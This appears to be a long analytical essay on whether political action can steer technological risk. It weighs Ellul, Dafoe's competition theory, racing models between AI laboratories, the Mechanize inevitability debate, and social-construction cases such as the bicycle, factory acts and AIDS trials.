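A treaty in which states renounce a weapon they could build looks like nonpower written into law. Ellul might have replied that only states whose citizens already accepted the ethic of nonpower would sign and keep such a treaty. Even so, the law would help those citizens hold their governments to that ethic, so politics would have some role.

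Theodore Kaczynski, who murdered three people with bombs, adopted Ellul's premise that the technological system is beyond human control and argued that reform must therefore fail. This does not follow, because a reform can achieve its purpose when nobody governs the system as a whole. Even if reform did fail, that would not justify killing, and murder does not bring technique under control. Ellul's own remedy was to renounce power.

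### Lead and its replacements

Environmental regulation is a good test of Ellul's view, because it has grown enormously since he wrote and has had some clear successes. One of the clearest is the removal of lead from gasoline. Refiners began adding lead in the 1920s as a cheap way to make engines run smoothly, and the practice spread to nearly every country with cars. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s. Over the next four decades, the phase-out and limits on lead in paint and other products cut the average level of lead in young American children's blood by more than 90 percent. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021.

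Ellul could explain much of the phase-out of leaded gasoline, which almost exactly matches his description of self-augmentation. The phase-out required a federal agency, measuring stations, laboratory tests and pages of technical rules. One reason for it was that lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to clean up exhaust, so one technology was removed partly to accommodate another. Some American refiners replaced lead with a compound called MTBE, which leaked from storage tanks into groundwater, and several states had to ban that as well.

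But children are much safer than they were. Ellul held that every technique has unforeseen effects, which often do more harm than the technique does good. Here the side effect was far smaller than the harm that regulators removed. Ellul was right that regulation would lead to more regulation, but it doesn't follow that the later problems will be as bad as the earlier ones. California's flame retardants fit his account better, at least until the state rewrote its fire rule.

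The case of leaded fuel is weaker evidence that politics can reach the underlying driver of technological risk. People kept making cars and looking for better fuel additives, and Ellul would say that the search for efficiency continued by other means. As evidence that politics had reached the driver, he would want to see people give up a useful technique without replacing it with a better one.

Social movements have sometimes achieved this, for instance by preventing the construction of nuclear plants. In his chapter on the state, Elwell calls them a potent force against unbridled technical development, which they often block or change. In his introduction, however, he writes that they do not challenge technique and even help to spread it, since they rely on organization, propaganda, planning and regulation. Both statements can be true, but the first matters more for risk, because a plant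 that protesters block is not built, even if they relied on technique to block it.

### Could any evidence count against him?

An early reviewer, a leading sociologist, said that nobody could falsify Ellul's thesis because it was largely true by definition. The criticism has merit. If technique includes every rational and efficient method, then any law that works well is technique, and so is any agency that enforces it. Politics can then control technique only by using technique, but this is no more alarming than the fact that people can correct a bad argument only by using another argument. The alarming claim is that nobody can stop or redirect technical development, and the definition does not support it.

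Ellul sometimes shifts from one claim to the other. McCormick's inferior molding machines seem to contradict a law that people always adopt the most efficient method. Ellul could reply that the machines were an efficient way to break a union, but if efficiency at any goal counts, every purchase confirms the law. He similarly explained jazz, professional sport and progressive schools as ways of adapting people to technical society. Matlack, who is sympathetic to Ellul, admits that such assertions are "rotten sociology" if Ellul meant them literally.

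Ellul's defenders have several replies. His translator, John Wilkinson, thought that he exaggerated on purpose to make the danger visible. Katherine Temple, in a 1980 essay on his sociology, read him as showing where society would end up if nothing checked its present course. Matlack compares technique to a trail map, which leaves out most of the landscape but shows walkers how the remaining features connect. These are reasonable ways to read a difficult book, but they weaken it as an argument against governance, because neither a deliberate exaggeration nor a description that omits most laws can show that a particular law will fail.

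Elwell defends Ellul more convincingly. He argues that critics should judge a large social theory by how well it fits the evidence, not by how gloomy it is, and that more than 70 years of history now allow them to do so. He thinks Ellul's theory has held up well, because large organizations have multiplied, surveillance has become routine and hard to notice, and propaganda has grown more sophisticated. Elwell also reports failures, so at least some of Ellul's claims can be tested against evidence. Ellul thought it unthinkable that states would leave mass communication in private hands without strong oversight, and media empires such as Rupert Murdoch's proved him wrong. Elwell thinks Ellul also overrated dictatorships, since they suppress the criticism that would correct their mistakes.

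But the successes Elwell cites mostly confirm that technique has grown, which few of Ellul's opponents would deny. They do not show that politics was unable to slow or redirect that growth, since voters and governments often wanted it. Elwell also sees AI as an example of the loss of human choice that Ellul described, because technicians keep insisting that nobody can stop or even slow its development. That is evidence of what technicians believe, and some of them benefit when others believe it. Even Langdon Winner, who took Ellul's idea of autonomous technology very seriously, thinks citizens can have a say in how engineers design things.

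Ellul gave one reason for pessimism that does not depend on the definition of technique. He said a democratic government may have scruples about using a new method, but it also faces economic competition, war and terrorism, and must eventually make full use of the available techniques or perish. This claim is about rivals rather than efficiency itself, and historians can check it by looking at what has happened to societies that held back.

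## The view that competition punishes whoever holds back

Competition is enough to support Ellul's remark that a government must eventually use every available technique or perish, even without a theory of technique. A state that declines a weapon may lose a war to a state that built it, and a company that declines a cheaper process may lose its customers. On this view, competition is the underlying driver of technological risk, and societies will keep building dangerous things even if nobody in them wants mastery over nature or values efficiency for its own sake.

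### Selection among societies

The political scientist Allan Dafoe set out a careful version of this view in "On Technological Determinism" (2015). He thought scholars mostly used the word "determinism" to dismiss claims they disliked, and that they were discarding a useful idea. His own theory, which he called military–economic adaptationism, holds that military and economic competition keeps societies and their technologies on fairly predictable paths.

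Competition between societies resembles natural selection. Societies differ in the technologies they use and the institutions they build around them, and some combinations produce more wealth or military power. Societies with these stronger combinations conquer their neighbors, outgrow them or frighten them into copying, so the combinations spread whether or not people like them.

Copying by rivals is often enough to spread a military practice. In 1870 Prussia and its German allies moved a large conscript army to the border by rail and invaded France. After France lost, it extended conscription in 1872, and Russia did the same in 1874, though neither country had come to like Prussian methods. France already had plenty of railways before the war, but its army had mobilized in confusion, so it needed to copy Prussia's organization as much as its use of trains.

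The mechanism takes time, and it works only where rivals are strong enough to punish a society for holding back and the technology gives an advantage. The condition Dafoe stresses most is the scale at which a scholar looks. Someone who studies one factory for three years, as Winner did with McCormick's molding machines, will find choices, quarrels and accidents, while someone who compares whole civilizations over several centuries will find that societies without firearms or steam power mostly either acquired them quickly or came under the rule of societies that had them. Both scholars can be right, because McCormick could survive three years of bad castings, but a firm that made them for thirty would probably have gone out of business.

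So technology may be close to determined over centuries while people still have choices over years. Dafoe's theory is consistent with a government successfully refusing a technology this decade. For technological risk, the shorter period is often the one that matters. Twenty more years without an engineered pandemic would be a short time in the history of civilization, but would give researchers most of a career to work on vaccines.

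A technology can spread by selection and still be bad for everyone. Natural selection corrects mistakes by killing the organisms that make them while the rest survive. Competition between societies gives no protection against a technology that destroys the whole world, because the societies that refused it would be destroyed too, and nobody would be left to copy them.

Politics can still be useful, because rivalry varies in strength. Ohio and Michigan, for example, do not build missiles to defend against each other. Dafoe later founded a research center on the governance of AI, which suggests he did not think governance was hopeless.

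### Why two laboratories race

Selection describes what happens to societies in the long run. A simple game explains why people may still bring about a danger they can see. In the game, two AI laboratories, A and B, can each race ahead or restrain themselves for safety. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each laboratory.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
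| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when nobody is greedy or mistaken about the risks. The director of laboratory A can sincerely tell a newspaper that everyone ought to slow down, and still race. Warning the director will not help, because the director already knows about the danger.

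The result depends on the numbers, though, which are based on the assumption that a lone racer wins a prize worth having and keeps it. In the game, the laboratories also choose only once, at the same time, and cannot make a binding agreement. Competition is an underlying driver of AI risk only to the extent that real laboratories and governments are in a similar situation.

### More teams and more information

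*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a more detailed model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions lower a team's score, *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

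A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose there are *n* teams and one cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses total safety.

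Teams that know more behave differently. A team that knows only its own capability will take risks if it is weak, since it has little hope of winning otherwise. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, but it takes whatever risks it needs to stay ahead of the runner-up, so its safety depends on the size of its lead. With maximum enmity and μ = 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

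| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this example, more teams and more information both make disaster more likely. The effect of information is surprising because people usually expect openness to make things safer. But when enmity is low and precautions slow a team down a lot, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own, although knowing no one's capability, not even their own, is never worse than either. More teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and a weak team is less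 likely to beat four others than one.

In the model, people can reduce competition even if they cannot eliminate it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and favoring research in which recklessness brings little advantage. In the example above, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60 percent to 20 percent for five teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own.

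The percentages are not estimates for real laboratories, because nobody has measured enmity or μ. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, and that no regulator or customer punishes carelessness. Maximum enmity is especially hard to believe if the disaster is human extinction, since a team would then have to regard losing the race as no better than death. Some people may talk that way about their rivals, but presumably few would act on it.

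### The case that the future is already written

Dafoe left room for choice over short periods, and the racing model left room for agreements. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) leave less room for choice. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where any barriers people put in its way only delay its arrival at the bottom. In their view, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides now, including AI that fully replaces human workers.

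The three authors run Mechanize, a start-up whose business is automating work, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. This gives them a commercial interest in the conclusion.

They base part of their argument on simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminum. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The authors think AI follows the same pattern. They estimate from Nvidia's chip sales that enough computing power to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained the model two years later.

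Hall and Héroult might have read the same journals, so the authors also look at societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities laid out on a grid, money, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and professional armies. The authors conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They compare this to octopuses and vertebrates, which evolved similar eyes separately.

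Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that governments have held some technologies back, but argue that restraint is easy when a good substitute exists. A country that gives up nuclear power can burn coal or gas, but nuclear weapons have no substitute. They think efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. They don't count human cloning as a counterexample because its advantages would take decades or centuries to appear.

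On this view, a country would find it nearly impossible to refuse AI that could do every job. A person with a vacuum cleaner, for example, can clean only one room at a time, while a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. A country that still relied on a person to clean each room would fall behind.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence for the narrower claim that a technology will probably be developed even if one inventor holds back. The world would still have had cheap aluminum without Hall, and if one laboratory gives up on powerful AI, another will probably build it. But no government had forbidden Hall or Héroult to smelt aluminum, and neither had any reason to stop, so their case is little evidence of what would happen if every country capable of an invention agreed not to pursue it. In the two-lab game, such an agreement corresponds to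 both labs holding back.

### Wheels, llamas and coordination

In the reply *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago compares the essay to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whom to save and whom to damn. Drago objects that anyone who believes technology's course is likewise decided in advance can work on a harmful technology without feeling to blame. Drago also has a commercial interest as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI meant to help individuals compete instead of replacing them.

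Drago's best counterexample is the wheel, which Mechanize lists among the inventions that different civilizations developed independently. People in Mesoamerica knew about wheels and put them on small figures that may have been toys. They also built raised, paved roads, one more than sixty miles long, but they had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels.

A common explanation is that Mesoamerica had no animals suitable for pulling carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry packs, not to pull anything. This does not fully refute the explanation, since llamas lived thousands of miles from Mexico and cannot pull very much. But the example still weakens the claim that a useful invention quickly follows once its ingredients are available.

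The Aztecs' lack of carts damages Dafoe's theory much less, because a society can go without a technology for a very long time if its rivals do too. The Aztecs had plenty of enemies, but none of their neighbors had carts either, so nobody lost a war for lack of them. Then the Spanish arrived with wheels, horses and steel, and within a few years the local people could no longer choose to go without.

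Drago also objects that the essay's thesis narrows as it goes on. The essay first claims that inventions appear almost spontaneously once they become possible, but by the time it discusses nuclear power, it claims only that technologies with an overwhelming advantage are inevitable. Drago thinks this version cannot be tested, because the authors can say that any technology people gave up lacked an overwhelming advantage.

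This objection is fair to the essay as written, but the authors could repair the thesis. They would have to say in advance how large and how quick an advantage must be, then look for cases of restraint above that threshold. Their treatment of cloning suggests how tempting it is to set the threshold afterwards. The repaired thesis would be close to Dafoe's and far from the claim that the future is already written.

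Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the essay that its authors treat humanity's ability to coordinate as fixed. Kulveit grants that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but sees a trend towards acting more deliberately on a large scale, and thinks a civilization that could do so could choose which technologies to develop. Kulveit describes a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build technology that takes power away from humans.

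History offers some support, since states now coordinate on matters like aviation safety and disease control, which nobody managed internationally in 1800. But coordination would have to improve before the dangerous technology arrived, and Kulveit's comment gives no evidence that it will. If Kulveit is right about the trend, though, delay is more valuable than Mechanize allows, because a later civilization may be better able to handle the same technology.

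### What "eventually" leaves open

Even if somebody will eventually build AI that can do every job, delaying it can still be worthwhile, just as medical care is worthwhile although everyone eventually dies.

The date at which a technology arrives can change a great deal. China kept silk-making from reaching the Mediterranean for centuries, although foreigners paid enormous prices for the cloth. According to the historian Procopius, monks smuggled silkworm eggs to Constantinople in the sixth century. Software is easier to smuggle, so nobody should expect a delay of centuries for AI, but even a few years could matter. Drago argues that individual decisions brought today's AI forward by decades. Google published the design behind modern language models when it could have kept it secret, donors backed OpenAI when it was a nonprofit that could offer no returns, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although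 most people there did not expect it to succeed. "Decades" is a guess, and Mechanize could answer that computing power set the pace, but if people can speed up a technology, they can presumably also delay it.

Who builds the technology, and how carefully, also matters. In the racing model, somebody always builds the AI, but the chance of disaster in the example with μ = 2 ranges from zero to about two thirds, depending on the number of teams and what they know. The order of inventions matters too. Drago points out that nobody needs bigger arrows before making bigger shields, and sees no reason in principle why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them. Differential technological development is based on this idea, and it makes sense even if both tools are bound to arrive.

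Restraint can make things worse when laboratories compete. If only the most careful laboratory slows down, the same technology may arrive slightly later from a careless one. A delay also has to be long enough for someone to use it for safety research or negotiation.

Mechanize accepts that people can change when full automation arrives. It says the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or leave it to others, and it argues for hastening it. Inevitability alone is not a reason to hurry, so the argument needs a separate claim that the benefits of full automation, including medical cures for billions of people, far outweigh its drawbacks.

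That claim is open to dispute. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett guessed at a one in three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Barnett and his colleagues expect people to live on investments, welfare and charity instead, and note that rich countries already redistribute a great deal of income. Drago doubts that governments would keep this up once they no longer needed their citizens' work, and points to oil states that have neglected their people. This dispute is about how fast to go and who should pay, and legislatures regularly debate such questions.

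### Whether belief in the race creates it

Many critics say that the belief that a technology is inevitable is self-fulfilling. If officials think nobody can stop it, they will not try, and its arrival will seem to prove them right. In *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, Dotson (2015) treats such beliefs as a barrier to democratic control over new technologies and sees very little practical progress toward that control.

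In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) looked for these beliefs in one manifesto from each of three camps in the AI debate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superhuman AI could exterminate humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) opposes AI that harms marginalized people. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined each text's vision of the future, its view of the social order, the role it gives to science, and how much control it attributes to people.

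Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism in the views of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments build an international "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen thinks free markets and technology lead to abundance, and that regulators can only get in the way. DAIR explicitly rejects determinism, but Oldenburg and Papyshev think it treats growing inequality as inevitable unless communities resist from below. They see similar assumptions in government policy, such as China's treatment of AI as indispensable to economic modernization.

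The study is weak evidence that such beliefs are self-fulfilling. One text cannot represent a whole camp, and Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not explain how these ideas reach policymakers. They also use the word "deterministic" too broadly, since warning that something will happen unless people act is not fatalism. MIRI calls for political action in its text and DAIR defends the right to refuse a technology, so both are trying to prevent the futures they predict.

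*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) offers better evidence, because it documents people using the race as a reason to drop particular rules. In 2025 President Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI safeguards, calling its requirements a threat to American technological leadership. OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security. China's draft rules for generative AI included a blanket licensing requirement, which the final 2023 version omitted. Abiri admits that the motives are harder to establish in China, where officials deliberate in private. American politicians and companies may also cite the race because it suits them, and some would probably have opposed the rules anyway.

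Abiri accepts that there is a race but disputes that a country becomes safer by giving up regulation to win it. Abiri argues that none of the three conditions this would require holds: a lead that lasts, rules that had been slowing the country down enough to matter, and a gain in security larger than the new dangers.

Abiri cites figures from Stanford University on whether a lead in AI can last. On a popular ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although private investment in AI was more than ten times larger in the United States than in China. Those figures are now old, but the best openly released Chinese models are still only some months behind the leading American ones. A lead of a few months might still be decisive if AI began to improve itself very quickly, and people who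 want to race often have this possibility in mind.

The evidence on speed is more mixed than Abiri suggests. A British program that lets financial firms test products under supervision cut the time they needed for authorization by 40 percent, and American regulators now review new drugs much faster than they did before 1992. But the British firms had to apply for places, so they may have been unusually promising. Abiri also reports that the Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for roughly six months while regulators assessed it. This shows that China does restrain its companies, although American opponents of regulation tend to assume otherwise, and that safety rules can delay a product by half a year, which is a long time when leads last only months.

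Abiri's strongest argument is that racing without safeguards threatens everyone's security, including the winner's. A country that does so helps create tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which soon spread to its enemies. Eventually it may deploy an AI that nobody can control.

In the two-lab game, this means that the lone racer's prize is smaller than 4. Suppose it is only 2, because the lead soon disappears and the dangers remain. If A expects B to hold back, A now does better by holding back too, since 3 is more than 2. If A expects B to race, racing is still better, since 1 is more than 0. With these numbers, A should hold back whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to do so.

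The charge that belief in a race is self-fulfilling applies to this second game but not to the original one. In the original, with a prize of 4, each laboratory races whatever it believes about the other, so a more hopeful essay would change nothing. In the second, with a prize of 2, two laboratories that trust each other will not race, but two that believe the race is inevitable will make it happen. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt about a German atomic bomb had a similar effect.

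Abiri concludes that the only way to win is not to play. But even with the smaller prize, a laboratory that stops while its rival continues gets 0, so this is good advice only for a laboratory with reason to think its rival will stop too.

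## The view that technology can be redesigned democratically

Scholars who want to redesign technology democratically blame its dangers on the interests that owners and designers have built into it, which other people can contest. They deny that technology as such is the underlying driver. They start from the fact that people often choose the standard by which competitors are judged. The organizers of a cycle race, for example, reward speed but also decide what counts as a bicycle.

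### How the bicycle got its shape

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, asked how the "safety" bicycle, with its two low wheels, replaced the penny-farthing, with its huge front wheel. Cyclists in the 1880s saw many rival machines, not the steady improvement that appears in hindsight. Lawson's Bicyclette, which now looks like an ancestor of the modern bicycle, failed commercially.

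Pinch and Bijker start with the "relevant social groups", each made up of people who attach the same meaning to the bicycle. Young men with money and nerve rode the penny-farthing for sport. Respectable people thought women should not ride it, though an advice columnist wrote in 1885 that a young lady might be excused if she had no other way to get to church. Some people hated bicycles enough to throw stones at the riders and push sticks into the wheels.

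Since these groups had different problems, engineers had no single best design to find. Pinch and Bijker call this "interpretative flexibility". John Dunlop and his supporters, for example, offered the air-filled tire as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists did not mind vibration, the public laughed at the tire's sausage shape, and some engineers expected it to slip on muddy roads. Then a racing bicycle fitted with air tires beat all its rivals, and soon no serious racer used anything else.

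An argument over a design ends when the relevant groups regard their problem as solved, which Pinch and Bijker call "closure". For example, racers and the public accepted the air-filled bicycle tire as the answer to a new problem, how to go as fast as possible.

The faster machine does not always win, though Ellul would hardly have been surprised when it did. In 1933 the French cyclist Francis Faure broke the record for distance ridden in an hour on a recumbent, a bicycle whose rider leans back with feet forward. The next year the sport's international federation barred recumbents from its races and records, and they remained a curiosity. Ahmed and colleagues (2014) think the federation, as a "super actor", helped to end the argument about what a bicycle could be.

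The recumbent also shows a weakness in the original model, because a federation has far more influence than a few riders. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, say the model centers on what groups do, which leaves open why some groups have more power than others. Rosen (1993), in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, objects that it separates the development of a design from the wider society. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, quote a harsher complaint from Winner, that constructivists open the black box of technology and reveal a "remarkably hollow" one, since they avoid judging the technology or asking how it affects human life.

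### Interests inside the design

In *Democratic Rationalization*, an essay first published in 1992, Feenberg argues that corporate leaders, engineers and physicians decide more about daily life than all the institutions of government do. They do this partly through what he calls the "technical code", the standards by which designers turn social demands into specifications. Engineers come to see these standards as ordinary good practice and forget that anybody chose them.

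For generations, for example, American architects put steps in front of public buildings, and few people thought of this as a decision about who could take part in public life. Winner describes how disabled Americans organized in the 1970s to point out that this choice excluded them. Federal law has required accessible entrances in new public buildings since the early 1990s, and architects now routinely draw ramps.

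Nobody had to intend the exclusion, and Feenberg, following Karl Marx, makes the same point about factories in *Critical Constructivism*. Competition forces owners to cut costs whatever their personal motives, and managers who do not answer to their workers tend to choose machines that preserve this freedom, which Feenberg calls "operational autonomy".

Feenberg uses "democratic rationalization" to mean change that comes from the people a technology affects and gives them more control over it. He chose the phrase to provoke followers of Max Weber, who thought that rational organization leads to an "iron cage" of bureaucracy. Feenberg thinks this happens only when the people at the top do the organizing.

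He accuses Heidegger and Ellul of treating one kind of technology, which Western societies developed for conquest and control, as if it were all technology. Longo and Coeckelbergh report that he and Dana Belu also complained that Heidegger makes modern technology an "incurable disease with a cure". Nobody can escape enframing, the outlook that Heidegger thought no institution controls, if it governs everything, but if some people can escape it, others could presumably build on what they do. Longo and Coeckelbergh defend part of the older approach, because studies of single devices can miss how technologies set the conditions for politics.

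### Children in the cotton mills

Feenberg's most detailed historical case is a British dispute over factory work. In the early 1840s textile mills employed tens of thousands of children. In 1833 Parliament had barred most mills from hiring children under nine, and in 1844 it debated a new bill. Lord Ashley, the leading campaigner, wanted to limit women and teenagers to ten hours of work a day. He said better machinery was replacing men with women and children, whose health it would destroy. He was also outraged that factory women were forming clubs and meeting to drink and smoke.

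Mill owners replied that the machines needed small workers, and that adults would do the same tasks less efficiently. They predicted poverty, unemployment and lost trade. Sir James Graham warned that shorter hours would make it harder to recover the cost of machinery and would be fatal in the "close race of competition" with foreign manufacturers. Feenberg calls Graham the owners' representative, though Graham was the Home Secretary and the bill was his own.

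The 1844 act limited younger children to six and a half hours a day, and in 1847 Parliament granted the ten-hour day. The predicted disaster never came. Owners ran their machines faster. Drawing on factory inspectors' reports, Marx described a Preston manufacturer who cut the day from twelve hours to eleven and got the same output at the same cost. British cotton exports went on growing, with interruptions, until 1913. Children gradually moved from the mills into schools, and Feenberg argues that engineers later designed machines for the more skilled workers the schools produced, so the technology's supposed need for children disappeared.

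The law may deserve only part of the credit. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that changes in machinery and rising family incomes were already reducing child labor, and that the factory acts only hastened its decline. Britain also had a long industrial lead, and Prussia and France had passed their own child labor laws, so Parliament was taking a smaller risk than an AI laboratory that stops while its rival continues. Still, the owners' prediction about what their technology required was wrong. Parliament stopped mills from competing by working children for twelve hours, though they continued to compete in other ways.

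### What users and patients changed

People outside Parliament can sometimes change a technology too. In the early 1980s the French telephone company began giving its customers a small terminal, the Minitel, for looking up information in databases. It designed the terminal to look like a telephone accessory because it feared that households would reject anything resembling office equipment. Some users concluded that they ought to be able to talk to each other, and many came to use the Minitel mainly for anonymous chat, in search of amusement, company and sex. Feenberg sees this as users redefining the computer.

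The telephone company charged for most services by the minute, so it made money from users' long conversations. It might have been less tolerant of a change that cost it money.

AIDS patients faced more resistance. In the United States in the 1980s, the only legal way to get most experimental AIDS drugs was to join a clinical trial. Researchers wanted clean data, so they gave some patients a placebo and often excluded people taking other medicines. But the trial was the patients' only hope of treatment, so some pooled their pills to make sure everyone got at least some of the drug, which spoiled the data.

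AIDS activists, many of them from ACT UP, taught themselves virology and statistics. They blockaded the Food and Drug Administration's headquarters in 1988, and within two years they had won places on the committees that planned federal trials. Regulators began to let some patients take promising drugs outside the trials, and researchers relaxed their rules on who could join. Feenberg, who devotes a chapter of *Alternative Modernity* (1995) to the conflict, argues that patients made medical research serve care as well as the search for a cure.

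The activists wanted faster access to drugs, which has its own risks. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which former ACT UP members had founded, urged regulators not to approve a new drug, saquinavir, until a larger trial had shown whether it helped. Giving people more say over a technology does not automatically make it safer, since they may want it sooner and with less testing.

### Winner's two claims

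Winner makes two claims about the politics of technology, and only one helps Feenberg. The first is that a design can settle a political dispute. His best-known example is the low overpasses that Robert Moses built over Long Island's parkways. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the curb, too little for a twelve-foot bus, so people without cars could not easily reach the beach. Winner repeated a claim by Moses's biographer that Moses built them low to keep out poor and Black people. According to Neff (2025), in *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, historians now largely discount this claim.

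Winner's claim holds up because it does not depend on anyone intending harm. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests tomatoes in a single pass, along with tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could withstand it. The machine saved five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs had been lost by the late 1970s. The researchers did not intend to ruin small farmers, but they worked in a university system that had favored big growers for decades, and a different system could have paid for different machines.

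The second claim is that some technologies require a particular form of power, or at least fit it much better than any other. Any government that keeps an atomic bomb, democratic or not, needs a strict chain of command to control it. Winner feared that plutonium fuel would have similar effects, because the danger of theft would justify background checks, wiretaps and perhaps martial law.

Winner's argument about such technologies helps the sceptics a great deal. He says that no change of design makes a significant difference, so what matters is the decision whether to adopt them at all. Politics then gets one real chance to intervene, usually before the harms are clear and while rival states are making the same decision. After adoption, anyone who objects to the security measures looks like a dreamer. Winner is closer to Ellul here than to Feenberg. In *Radical Upheavals in the Sixties and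 Since*, a talk to the International Jacques Ellul Society, Winner (2016) called Ellul's diagnosis of modern politics "increasingly prophetic".

The decision to adopt a technology is still political, and the technology's requirements can turn out to be less strict than they seem. France has used plutonium fuel in ordinary power reactors since 1987. Its nuclear industry is secretive and heavily guarded, but the country has not needed martial law to protect it.

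In *Artificial Intentions*, Keymolen and van der Haak (2026) apply both claims to AI in government. They think officials can design AI with public values in mind, as the first claim suggests. But they also argue that AI's need for data, expertise and infrastructure draws governments into partnerships with private companies and can entrench existing inequalities. Officials who treat AI as just a tool will not notice these effects in time to resist them. In *Do AI Systems Have Politics?*, Tafani goes further and thinks no technical choice can alter the politics of systems that base decisions on predictions of what individuals will do, so governments have to decide whether to use such systems at all.

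AI in general seems to fit better with Winner's weaker version, in which a technology favors an arrangement without requiring it. Its users have much more choice about how to organize control than the owners of an atom bomb do. A tax office can run an openly available model on its own computers, although hiring a large technology company may be easier.

### Who chooses the direction of innovation

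The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson reach a conclusion close to Feenberg's by a different argument. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they dispute the belief that new technology eventually raises everyone's wages, which they call the "productivity bandwagon". This happens only if the technology makes employers want more workers and workers are strong enough to claim a share of the gains. A machine that merely replaces people can raise output per worker and still leave most workers worse off.

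They argue that innovation follows the vision of whoever has power, including the power to persuade. Ferdinand de Lesseps built the Suez Canal without locks, and its success helped him convince French investors in the 1880s that he could do the same in Panama. About 22,000 people died there, many of malaria and yellow fever, before his company collapsed.

Acemoglu and Johnson's longest example is Britain's Industrial Revolution. For most of a century, factory owners became rich while workers' real wages barely rose and their hours grew longer. Conditions improved in the later nineteenth century, after workers organized unions, many of them won the vote, and Parliament passed laws on factories and public health. New industries such as the railways also created many kinds of skilled work. Acemoglu and Johnson think a similar shift is possible with AI, towards tools that make workers more useful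 instead of replacing them.

Their argument is mainly about who gains from technology, so it applies only partly to technological risk. Unions have a clear reason to resist a machine that takes their members' jobs, but less reason to resist a weapons program that employs them.

### From one design to the overall course

A sceptic can accept all these cases and still be unconvinced, because ramps, shorter shifts and fairer trials changed particular technologies while technology as a whole kept becoming more powerful. Dafoe points out that choices that are obvious in a single factory can be hard to see when looking across centuries.

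The Soviet Union is a difficult case for Feenberg. It abolished private ownership of industry, yet its factories had much the same machines and top-down management as Western ones. If interests shape technology, different interests should have produced different technology. Feenberg replies that the Soviets imported Western machines and management methods, which the interests of Western owners had already shaped. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a revolutionary government copied its enemies. Part of the reason is that Stalin feared military defeat if Soviet industry did not catch up, which again makes competition the underlying driver.

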